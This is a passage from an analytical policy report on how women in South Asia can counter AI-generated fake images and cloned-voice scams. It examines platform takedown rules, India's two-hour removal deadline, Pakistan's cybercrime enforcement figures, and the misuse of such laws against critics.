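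The matching works equally well in every country because it doesn't involve reading anything, but StopNCII is harder to use for women who can't read its website or who share a phone. There seems to be no published test of whether women who read only Urdu, Bengali or Sinhala can get through the website, and a translation wouldn't help the many who can't read. A woman who shares a phone has to keep the picture on it and open the site there, so a relative may find the picture or see that she visited the site. She could use a friend's phone, but only by sending her friend the picture. These women can realistically use the service mainly with a helper, ideally a helpline counsellor they can visit in person.

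### Languages and ordinary pictures

A moderator's decision about a nude image may depend on the caption, because Meta accepts a "vengeful" caption or comment as one sign that the woman did not consent. If neither the software nor the reviewer can read Sinhala, or Urdu typed in Roman letters, they will miss that evidence.

The best-known evidence on platform removal comes from a workshop that Gamage and colleagues ran in Sri Lanka. A technologist showed participants a clearly manipulated political post in Sinhala that had stayed up for weeks despite several reports, and said that similar posts in English had been removed within hours. The demonstration was not a controlled test, and the posts may have differed in ways other than language, such as who reported them. They were also political, and platforms may handle intimate pictures differently.

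Participants in India and Bangladesh also said that posts they had confirmed as fake stayed online after repeated reports. One Indian fact-checker sent forensic evidence about election content to a platform and got an automated rejection for "insufficient evidence". Platforms could show how much language affects removal by publishing removal times by language. If they don't, researchers could adapt the X audit by posting the same picture with equivalent captions in English, Sinhala and Bengali.

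Meta has announced plans to use more advanced AI for moderation, which it expects to add capacity in any language and adapt to local slang. The Oversight Board welcomed the plans but asked for independent oversight. The improvement Meta expects is plausible because current models handle Hindi and Bengali well, but better language understanding won't help with images that don't break the platform's rules.

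Much of the harm in Chayn's interviews came from pictures such as a fabricated hug. Meta's rule on intimate images does not cover these, because it requires the woman to be at least nearly nude or in a sexually suggestive pose. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, makes the same criticism of Meta's nudity policy in its *Submission by IFF on the Case of Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation* (2026) and asks Meta to base the policy on consent.

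Meta has a little-known rule against unwanted manipulated pictures, including non-sexual ones, but it applies only if the person shown reports the picture herself. The options therefore depend a good deal on the kind of picture.

| Picture | Rules on intimate images | Copyright claim | StopNCII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake nude made from her selfie | Apply | Arguable | Stops copies of that version |
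| Fake nude made from a friend's photo of her | Apply | Only through the friend | Stops copies of that version |
| Fabricated hug made from her selfie | Don't apply, but Meta's manipulated-picture rule may | Arguable | Not accepted |
| Her own selfie with an insulting caption | Don't apply | Strong | Not accepted |
| A stranger's real photo of her with a false caption | Don't apply | None | Not accepted |

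The woman in the bottom row has the fewest options. A harassment complaint might still succeed, but only if someone understands the caption.

Arora and colleagues warn that if platforms follow local standards of modesty, very conservative demands could lead them to censor pictures of women altogether. Platforms could avoid defining modesty by asking the woman shown whether she objects. But politicians could use the same rule to remove embarrassing pictures, so the Internet Freedom Foundation wants exceptions for journalism, parody and political speech. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Indicator that the Take It Down Act's short deadlines and large fines encourage platforms to remove content without ever checking the complaint.

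### Encrypted chats

In 2025, 34% of DRF's cases involved WhatsApp. WhatsApp can't check the pictures people send each other against StopNCII's list because the app is encrypted. A victim also can't report a picture in a group she doesn't belong to.

When a user reports a WhatsApp chat, their phone sends the company the last few messages, and the company can ban the sender's account. A group administrator can delete a picture for everyone in the group, though members who have already saved it keep their copies. The targeted woman's best option is therefore often to have a friend in the group take a screenshot showing the sender's number, report the message and ask the administrator to delete it. Helplines can also raise a case with WhatsApp. In the loan-app blackmail case in Assam, the explicit calls stopped after the helpline Meri Trustline contacted the company.

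WhatsApp limits how many chats a user can forward a message to at once, which slows the spread of images without anyone having to review them.

Instagram recently removed end-to-end encryption from its private messages, which allows Meta to check them for known intimate images. Harlan and colleagues point out, however, that private messaging can also be vital to women escaping a violent partner. Telegram does not use end-to-end encryption for its groups and channels, so it could run hash matching on the pictures abusers share there if it chose to.

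### Pictures that come back

Nobody has measured how often removed pictures reappear, but the available evidence suggests that it is common. In a pilot for the X audit, reporting one copy of a picture left an identical copy online, even when the same account had posted both. The RATI Foundation told the Oversight Board that offenders on Instagram often publish a video jointly from two accounts, and that Meta then penalises only one, so the offender carries on with the other. The Internet Freedom Foundation reports that a woman in a Delhi High Court case had to go back to the judges each time somebody uploaded her pictures again.

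The audit's lead author told Hindi that the Take It Down Act leaves survivors to search for the pictures, report them, and start again when they reappear on another site. The act also requires platforms to look for copies only if they are identical, so if a classmate generates a new version, the survivor has to report that one too. A better audit would repost each picture after its removal, once unchanged and once as a new version made from the same photograph, and time how long each stayed up.

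Acting against accounts might save more work than acting against pictures, since repeat users were responsible for over half of the confirmed Grok abuse. But in the Belgaum case, new accounts replaced the ones Instagram removed. To have much effect, a ban would have to cover the phone number or device behind the accounts, and an offender can still get round that with a new SIM card or a second phone.

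## Laws, police and courts in South Asia

Existing offences in India and Pakistan cover most abuse involving cloned voices and fake nudes, but victims have trouble getting anyone to enforce them. In the last nine months of 2025, Pakistan's cybercrime agency received 94,592 complaints and recorded 20 convictions. India puts more pressure on platforms. Since February 2026, they have had two hours to remove a fake nude after the woman it shows complains, but nobody seems to have published figures on how often they meet this deadline.

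### Offences in Indian law

India has no separate deepfake offence. Police rely on the Information Technology Act of 2000 (the IT Act) and the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, the criminal code that replaced the colonial penal code in 2024. *Cyber Crimes and Cyber Safety of Women* (2026), a report by the Lok Sabha Committee on the Empowerment of Women, a committee of Indian MPs, lists the IT Act offences and their penalties. The last two rows of the table below come from the criminal code.

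| What the offender does | Closest offence | Maximum on first conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a cloned voice to get money | Cheating by impersonation, section 66D | 3 years and ₹100,000 |
| Shares a fake nude | Publishing obscene material, section 67 | 3 years and ₹500,000 |
| Shares a fake sexual video | Publishing sexually explicit material, section 67A | 5 years and ₹1 million |
| Threatens to release a fake that would brand a woman unchaste | Criminal intimidation | 7 years |
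| Shares a fabricated hug | Forgery to harm someone's reputation | 3 years |

None of these offences requires the use of AI. A caller who mimics a cousin's voice commits the same offence as one who clones it, so the police in Indore would not have to prove that the voice was synthetic. This helps victims, who rarely have a recording.

The law fits fake nudes less well. Section 66E of the IT Act punishes people who capture or publish an image of someone's private parts without consent, which describes a leaked real picture well. A fake nude shows an invented body, so a defence lawyer can argue that the section doesn't apply. Police then fall back on obscenity, an offence against public decency that doesn't depend on consent. This may alarm a woman whose real pictures have leaked, because she also transmitted an obscene picture when she sent it to her boyfriend. The obscenity sections also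 apply only if somebody publishes or transmits the material, so a classmate who makes a fake nude and keeps it on his phone has probably committed no offence under them.

Twelve of the 18 offences in the IT Act are bailable, meaning the accused has a right to bail. These include publishing a still nude but not publishing a sexually explicit video, for which courts can keep a suspect in custody. A man who shared a fake nude of his neighbour would therefore normally be released within a day or so and return to living next door to the victim.

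Only police officers of the rank of inspector or above may investigate offences under the IT Act. Many small police stations have no inspector, so a woman's nearest station may be unable to investigate her case. The home ministry has proposed lowering the rank to sub-inspector. Committee members also said that police often hesitate to register these cases because they don't understand the technology or aren't sure which force is responsible. The committee wants officers to register complaints about intimate images and impersonation on the same day, wherever the offence took place.

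More training may not be enough. One central scheme had trained more than 24,600 police, prosecutors and judges, and an online platform had issued over 100,000 certificates, but the committee doubted that this had improved investigations. Its most useful proposal for women with little schooling is assisted reporting. Village childcare workers and staff at women's centres and local service kiosks would file complaints confidentially on a woman's behalf, and the national portal would have spoken guidance and picture icons. Confidentiality would have to hold in practice, because a village childcare worker may know the woman's mother-in-law.

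### Labels and the two-hour rule

India's IT ministry amended its rules for online platforms on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect ten days later. The Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2026) sets the old and new wording side by side.

| What the platform receives | Old limit | Limit since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A court order, or a notice from a senior official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
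| A complaint about a nude, sexual or impersonating image of the complainant | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| A complaint about most other banned content | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

Even the parliamentary committee had trouble keeping up, and its report gives the new limits in one chapter and the old ones in another.

The two-hour rule covers impersonation and "artificially morphed images" of the complainant as well as nudity, so a fabricated hug plausibly qualifies, even though platforms' own rules on intimate images usually exclude it. Someone else can also complain on the woman's behalf, which the friend in the Oversight Board's Instagram case could not do effectively. The rule doesn't clearly cover a genuine photograph with a false caption, because nobody has altered the picture. It can't help with a scam call, since there is nothing to take down, and it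 does little about pictures in WhatsApp chats that the company can't read.

Platforms may also comply by hiding a post only from users in India. A woman's neighbours would then not see the picture on the platform, but a relative working in Dubai still could, and could send it home.

The rest of the amendment covers "synthetically generated information", meaning audio or visual material that a computer has made or altered to seem real. Platforms must put a visible label on pictures and a spoken one at the start of audio. Where technically feasible, they must also embed permanent hidden data identifying the tool used. Large social networks must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and take reasonable steps to check the answer. The rules exempt routine editing, translation and similar work done in good faith.

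The spoken label is the only one of these measures that suits a listener who can't read, though scammers won't add it.

Companies that offer AI tools in India must also take technical steps to stop users from making intimate images without consent or deceptively misrepresenting a real person's voice or conduct. On paper, this makes undressing bots themselves unlawful, as well as the pictures they produce. The bots' operators and servers are often abroad or unknown, so the rule will probably have more effect on companies with Indian offices.

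Another provision requires platforms to warn users that the platform may disclose an offender's identity to the victim or the victim's representative, as far as other laws allow. This could help women who don't know who attacked them. The woman in Assam whom a loan app blackmailed might have used such a disclosure, although she would have learned little if the account was fake and registered to a stolen SIM card.

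### Whether anyone enforces the deadlines

A platform that ignores the rules can lose its "safe harbour", the legal protection against liability for what users post. The home ministry told the committee that it had taken no action against any platform. When a company was late, officials contacted its representative and held meetings. This evidence dates from mid-2025, before the new limits, so it is a better guide to the government's habits than to the effect of the new rules.

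In August 2026 a minister described the shorter limits to the lower house of Parliament, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026). The report covers what platforms must do but gives no compliance figures. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas thinks the limits "may be practically impossible to meet". In the X audit, even copyright removals took much longer than two hours, but X had no two-hour obligation to those complainants, and companies can add staff to meet a deadline when missing it is expensive.

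The existing figures cover government requests. By June 2025 the home ministry's cybercrime centre had sent platforms 141,206 links, and by the end of July platforms had removed 16,484 items through its newer portal, Sahyog. The totals cover different channels and dates, so dividing one by the other would not give a compliance rate. Neither total counts intimate images separately. To measure compliance with the two-hour rule, the ministry would need platforms to publish the time between each victim's complaint and the removal.

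Women can't use Sahyog themselves because it accepts requests only from law enforcement agencies, and a police notice needs the authority of a deputy inspector general or a more senior officer. The committee wants police to start a removal request within 24 hours. Even if police met that deadline and the platform then acted within its three-hour limit, the picture could stay up for 27 hours, compared with two if the woman complained to the platform successfully herself. The police route is still useful when a platform refuses.

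### Appeals and court orders

A user who disagrees with a platform's decision can appeal online to one of three Grievance Appellate Committees, which the central government appoints. The committees received 4,016 appeals between 2023 and 2025, fewer than four a day in a country with hundreds of millions of social media users. They rejected 1,682 (42%) because the subject fell outside their powers. Another 2,043 were "disposed of", a term that doesn't indicate who won. The totals also cover every kind of dispute, so they can't show whether the committees help women remove fakes.

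A high court can issue a much broader order. In July 2024 the Bombay High Court temporarily barred several companies from exploiting the singer Arijit Singh's name and voice, including through AI tools that turned other people's speech into his. Film stars have obtained similar orders from the Delhi High Court. These cases rest mainly on personality rights, which protect a famous person's control over the commercial use of their identity. A homemaker in Dibrugarh would have to rely on privacy or defamation law instead, and pay a lawyer before she could seek an order.

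Private individuals do sometimes succeed. In July 2025 the Madras High Court ordered the government to have intimate videos of a woman lawyer removed within 48 hours. Her profession presumably made it easier to bring the case. As the Delhi case showed, though, even when a court orders a website to remove a list of addresses, the woman still has to find any new copies herself.

### Getting money back

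People who lose money to a voice scam in India can call 1930, the national cybercrime line. Operators pass the transaction details to the banks, which try to hold the money before the thieves withdraw or transfer it. Banks have usually needed a court order to return it. The line is easier to use than a web form, and since December 2024 phone companies have played callers messages about it in regional languages, which can reach people who don't read.

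The home ministry's cybercrime centre cites an online survey in which 76% of 3,849 respondents knew about the line. This is weak evidence about women who are offline. The committee concluded that many women still don't know about the line or the complaint portal.

Money that the authorities freeze may take a long time to reach the victim, if it ever does. In Madhya Pradesh, victims got back 0.18% of their losses, which was less than 2% of the money frozen, although some of the rest may still have been waiting for a court. At 0.18%, the play-school owner in Indore could expect about ₹175 of her ₹97,500. A victim's chances depend a lot on how quickly she calls, because fraudsters can empty an account in minutes.

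Pakistani investigators can freeze accounts too. Sarwar and colleagues describe a woman in Britain who had sent money over several years to a man in Pakistan who promised to marry her. When she asked for it back, he threatened her. The cybercrime agency summoned him, seized his phone and froze his bank account. The inquiry was still open when she told her story, and she didn't mention getting any money back.

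### Pakistan's law and its results

Pakistan's Prevention of Electronic Crimes Act (PECA) dates from 2016, before the word "deepfake" was in use. The act still bans publicly displaying or transmitting a picture that places someone's face on a sexually explicit image, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. Other sections cover electronic fraud, misuse of identity information and sexual blackmail. Pakistan is therefore a test of what a specific law can achieve when victims must rely on an overstretched agency.

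*Unsafe online, unheard otherwise* (Ahmad, 2026) reports figures for the National Cyber Crime Investigation Agency (NCCIA) for the last nine months of 2025, obtained through a right-to-information request.

| Stage | Number | Share of complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints received | 94,592 | 100% |
| Closed without a formal inquiry | 73,332 | 77.5% |
| Formal inquiries | 21,260 | 22.5% |
| Police cases registered | 1,140 | 1.2% |
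| Cases sent to court | 651 | 0.7% |
| Convictions | 20 | 0.02% |

The bottom row understates a complaint's chance of success. Most of the 20 convictions probably came from cases that began in earlier years, and many of the 2025 cases will still be in court. The complaints cover all cybercrime, and some of those the agency closed may have been duplicates or not crimes. But the agency sent more than 30 times as many cases to court as ended in a conviction, and court delays can't explain why 77.5% of complaints never reached an inquiry.

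In December 2025 the agency's chief gave MPs different figures of 22,500 complaints, 620 registered cases and 26 convictions for the year (National Assembly of Pakistan, *Special Committee on Gender Mainstreaming meets*, 2025). Nukta, a Pakistani news outlet, reports that these complaints concerned crimes against women, which would explain the much smaller total. If so, the agency registered a case for 2.8% of women's complaints, more than double the rate for all complaints. That could mean officers take harassment more seriously than fraud, or that fraud victims file more complaints with nothing to investigate.

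The two conviction counts are consistent only if at least six of the 26 convictions came in the first three months of the year, or if the agency counted convictions differently for each. Both counts are too small to show trends reliably.

The chief also told MPs that each officer handles about 565 complaints on average, and that the agency lacks money, prosecutors and especially female investigators. Several committee members said the agency had not dealt with their own complaints.

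### Reaching the agency

Since PECA's 2025 amendments, ordinary police stations in Pakistan can't register cybercrime cases, according to The News, a Pakistani newspaper. They refer complainants to the NCCIA, which took over from the Federal Investigation Agency's cybercrime wing. If online abuse leads to a physical crime, the local police can register that crime separately. Putting all cybercrime cases in one specialist agency may improve investigations, but complainants can no longer register them at the nearest police station.

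Digital Rights Foundation's helpline refers most of its harassment cases to the agency. Sarwar and colleagues report that 51% of the harassment cases came from cities with an agency office, but their city table implies at least 59%. The table places 1,942 of all 3,012 cases in those cities. Even if all 426 non-harassment cases were among them, the remaining 1,516 would make up 59% of the harassment cases. If the table is right, distance affects fewer callers than the 51% figure suggests, though it may affect far more of the women who never call.

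Lahore accounts for 846 cases, Peshawar for 56 and Gwadar, on the Balochistan coast, for one. Even a woman who lives in one of these cities may have to visit the office several times. In Digital Rights Foundation's *Senate panel summons NCCIA chief over cybercrime complaint delays*, senators complain about technical faults in the online portal and slow responses to harassment.

At the office, officers may ask for the complainant's phone. Ahmad spoke to three women in Faisalabad, whose names were changed. Saira Aslam complained that a professional rival was running a defamation campaign against her on Facebook. She submitted links and screenshots, but says an officer mocked her complaint and told her the agency couldn't proceed unless she handed over her phone. Mah Noor, a teacher, withdrew her complaint after the same request. An officer told Fatima Idrees, a journalist, that her harasser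 might just be an angry boyfriend. The agency didn't respond to Ahmad's questions about such complaints.

Digital Rights Foundation says that the agency has no power to demand a complainant's phone at this stage. Under the official procedure, officers should finish verifying a complaint within 15 days and should look only at the reported content and basic details. An inquiry should normally take no more than 45 days, and the investigator should report within 60 days of registering a case. Maria Rustam, a lawyer in Faisalabad, told Ahmad that officials often seem to want to exhaust the complainant until she gives up.

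Handing over a phone is much harder for some women than for others. A woman who shares her phone with her mother would have to explain where it had gone. The phone may also hold the private pictures she is trying to keep from strangers, and the messages that prove what the blackmailer said. A verification officer could instead photograph the relevant messages while she holds the phone.

The helpline's report includes one woman's account of the process. A man she met through a Facebook group persuaded her to send him pictures, as well as money for a child in an orphanage he claimed to run. When she tried to end contact, he threatened to publish the pictures, and she paid him 30,000 rupees. He later demanded 100,000, and when she couldn't pay, he posted the pictures. Officers at the agency told her to wait 15 days, and then another 15 for a follow-up. She spent whole days in the waiting room,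 where other people said they had been coming for two years.

A friend's brother, a lawyer, pressed the agency to act, but this did not resolve the case. The lawyer then contacted the man directly and threatened legal action. The man deleted the pictures but kept threatening the woman. The prospect of prosecution had some effect in this case, but only when a lawyer raised it.

Technical limits can also end a case. A woman journalist complained in 2021 about fake accounts in her name. Investigators closed the case after nearly a year because, she says, they could not trace the internet addresses behind the accounts. The impersonation returned in 2023, 2024 and 2025. She also told Sarwar and colleagues that she had obtained data showing that several women who complained under PECA had suffered breaches of their private information. This is her account alone, but even a rumour of such breaches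 would keep many women from complaining.

Fornication is a crime in Pakistan, and the parliamentary committee on gender criticised recent rulings in which judges presumed consent and changed rape convictions to fornication convictions. The rulings didn't concern leaked pictures, but a woman who has to show officers genuine intimate pictures could also reasonably fear that they might use them against her as proof of a sexual relationship outside marriage.

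### Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and Nepal

Bangladesh replaced its Digital Security Act of 2018 with the Cyber Security Act in 2023, and the interim government replaced that with an ordinance in May 2025. The ordinance criminalises online sexual harassment, blackmail and revenge pornography, and its wording appears to cover AI-made as well as real material. Under the constitution, an ordinance lapses 30 days after the government lays it before a new parliament, unless parliament passes it. The 2025 ordinance's legal force therefore depends on whether the parliament elected in February 2026 passed it.

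The older Pornography Control Act of 2012 doesn't have this problem. It punishes people who use pornography to damage someone's reputation or extort money from them. Its definition of pornography includes graphics, so prosecutors could argue that it covers fake nudes, but it would not help someone targeted with a fabricated image of a hug.

Sri Lanka's Online Safety Act of 2024 makes it an offence to harass someone by publishing private information, which can include images. The act also covers online cheating by impersonation and provides for a commission that can order the removal of false statements. Critics objected that a body appointed by politicians would decide what was false, and successive governments have promised amendments.

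Nepali police have mostly relied on the Electronic Transactions Act of 2008, which bans publishing material online that is contrary to public morality or decent behaviour, with a maximum sentence of five years. The wording is broad enough to cover fake nudes, but also a great deal of journalism.

None of these three countries has a published record like Pakistan's that would show how its statutes have worked in practice. The best evidence is still the 2025 workshops in Sri Lanka and Bangladesh, which found that victims could not get practical help from the law. A better law passed since then would not by itself make that finding out of date, because enforcing it would still take trained officers and working offices.

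### Missing laws or missing access

Tattle and the RATI Foundation, drawing on Meri Trustline's cases, argue that Indian law is largely adequate but that victims can't get anyone to apply it. Lawyers at the Bangladeshi workshop, by contrast, said they had found no provision that fitted their clients' cases. The Indian parliamentary committee accepts that existing laws cover a wide range of offences, but thinks that spreading them across several statutes causes confusion and delay. It wants one comprehensive law on cybercrime that would also guarantee support for victims.

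The individual cases mostly support Tattle and RATI's view. Late charges and a missing forensic report held up the Babydoll Archi case, and police in Assam lacked the resources to pursue loan-app blackmailers across state lines. A deepfake offence in India would not solve either problem.

Pakistan has had an explicit offence for face-swapped pornography since 2016, yet victims there still wait in corridors. This is the strongest evidence that a new offence on its own would achieve little. It can't show that a law's wording never matters, because nobody knows how many of the 73,332 closed complaints failed for lack of a fitting offence.

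The law does have some gaps. Indian law has no clear offence for making a fake nude without sharing it, and it punishes violations of consent under obscenity provisions. In Pakistan, PECA's main offences against dignity and modesty require the offender to act "publicly". Mahnoor's husband sent the pictures privately to her relatives, so an officer could have doubted that these offences applied. That could partly explain why the cybercrime unit refused to help her.

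The Bangladeshi lawyers' claim is harder to accept as a general statement. The 2012 act seems usable for fake nudes, and the 2025 ordinance would cover more. But the lawyers may have been thinking of clothed fakes, or of cases that police had already refused to register under the older act. Such refusals can easily make it seem that no provision exists.

Two tests would help to separate the explanations. Helplines could record why police turn callers away, distinguishing "no offence" from "wrong office", "no evidence" and "go home". Researchers could also show officers versions of the same written complaint that differ only in whether the picture is nude or clothed, and ask whether they would register each one and under which section. If officers turned away cases the law clearly covers as often as doubtful ones, rewriting the law would be a poor use of effort.

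Foreign law may matter more where local institutions are weak. A company that has built a removal process to comply with the US Take It Down Act can offer it in Dhaka at little extra cost, and a woman there could use it without speaking to a police officer.

### When officials use the same powers against critics

Laws against online abuse can also harm women who speak publicly. According to Ahmad, a report by the Human Rights Commission of Pakistan, an independent non-profit, concluded that officials had often used PECA to target dissenters and enable censorship, and that the law had done little to protect women. Usama Khilji, a digital rights campaigner, told the parliamentary committee on gender that officials often misuse PECA's vague provisions against journalists, activists and political parties instead of using them to help victims.

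The country's telecoms regulator told the same committee that it had blocked more than 1.5 million web addresses in 2025. Of these, 6,042 related to defamation and impersonation and 13,780 to "immoral" content, together about 1.3%. This suggests that protecting people's reputations is a very small part of the regulator's work. The figures don't show how many of the other addresses were political, and some will have been scam or gambling sites.

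A ruling on PECA shows that it can be difficult to protect victims without also enabling censorship. One section punished people who knowingly spread false information that harmed someone's reputation. In April 2022, in a case brought largely by journalists' groups, the Islamabad High Court struck down the part about reputation as unconstitutional. That part could also have covered a husband who sent doctored pictures of his wife to her family. In 2025 Parliament added an offence of spreading false information likely to cause fear or unrest, punishable by up to three years in prison. The new offence more obviously protects the state's interests than those of a woman in that position.

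In Bangladesh, police arrested Khadijatul Kubra, a university student, in 2022 under one such law, the Digital Security Act, because of an online discussion she had hosted. She spent more than a year in jail. In Nepal, the government ordered 26 social media platforms blocked in September 2025 after they failed to register with it, arguing partly that registration would help control fake accounts and online crime. Police killed demonstrators during the mass protests that followed, and within days the government lifted the block and fell. While the block lasted, a victim in Nepal would have had more trouble seeing or reporting an abuser's posts, but people abroad could still have seen them.

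India's fast-removal rules carry a similar risk. Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026) reports that the IT ministry pressed platforms to act quickly against "misleading" content during protests in October 2026. The government also extended an order against Bitchat, an app that sends messages between phones by Bluetooth, ahead of a planned demonstration. Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reports that the ministry was considering a rule to make its advisories and guidelines binding on platforms. Such a rule would let an official create a new duty by publishing an advisory.

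The February amendment also lets each police administration authorise several senior officers to issue removal notices, whereas the previous wording assumed one officer. A senior civil servant, who works for the same government that issued the notices, reviews them monthly. With a three-hour limit for removal, a post about a protest will have disappeared long before the review.

Supporters of fast removal can fairly reply that India's two short deadlines serve different purposes. The two-hour limit starts when a person complains about a picture of herself. The three-hour limit starts when a court or an official objects to content, which may be a post criticising the official's own minister. Parliament could keep the two-hour limit and restrict the three-hour limit to court orders without making fake nudes harder to remove.

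That reply works very well for nudity and less well for impersonation. A politician could describe an obviously satirical AI video as impersonation and demand its removal within two hours, too little time for a moderator to consider the joke. Limiting the two-hour rule to nude and sexual pictures would protect satire but not cover the fabricated hug. A reasonable compromise would be to give platforms longer for clothed pictures, perhaps the existing 36 hours, and require a person to review them. Private citizens should get the benefit of the doubt more readily than people in power.

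Telling users why their posts were removed would help them contest bad decisions. On 2 December 2026 the IT ministry advised platforms to share government removal notices, including the alleged violation, with the affected users, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). The advice doesn't cover blocking orders under section 69A of the IT Act, which the government uses for matters such as national security and public order. The advice also isn't binding, though it would become binding under the rule that critics feared in August.

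Some proposals meant to protect women could hurt them more directly. The Indian parliamentary committee wants all social media, dating and gaming platforms to verify users' identities, so that abusers can't hide behind fake profiles. This might deter a jealous classmate, but some women also rely on hiding their identities. Balochi women have used men's names on Facebook, and the poet Nargis returned to the internet without showing her face. If platforms had to record who these women were, an employee, a hacker or a relative in the police could get hold of the records and put them in danger.
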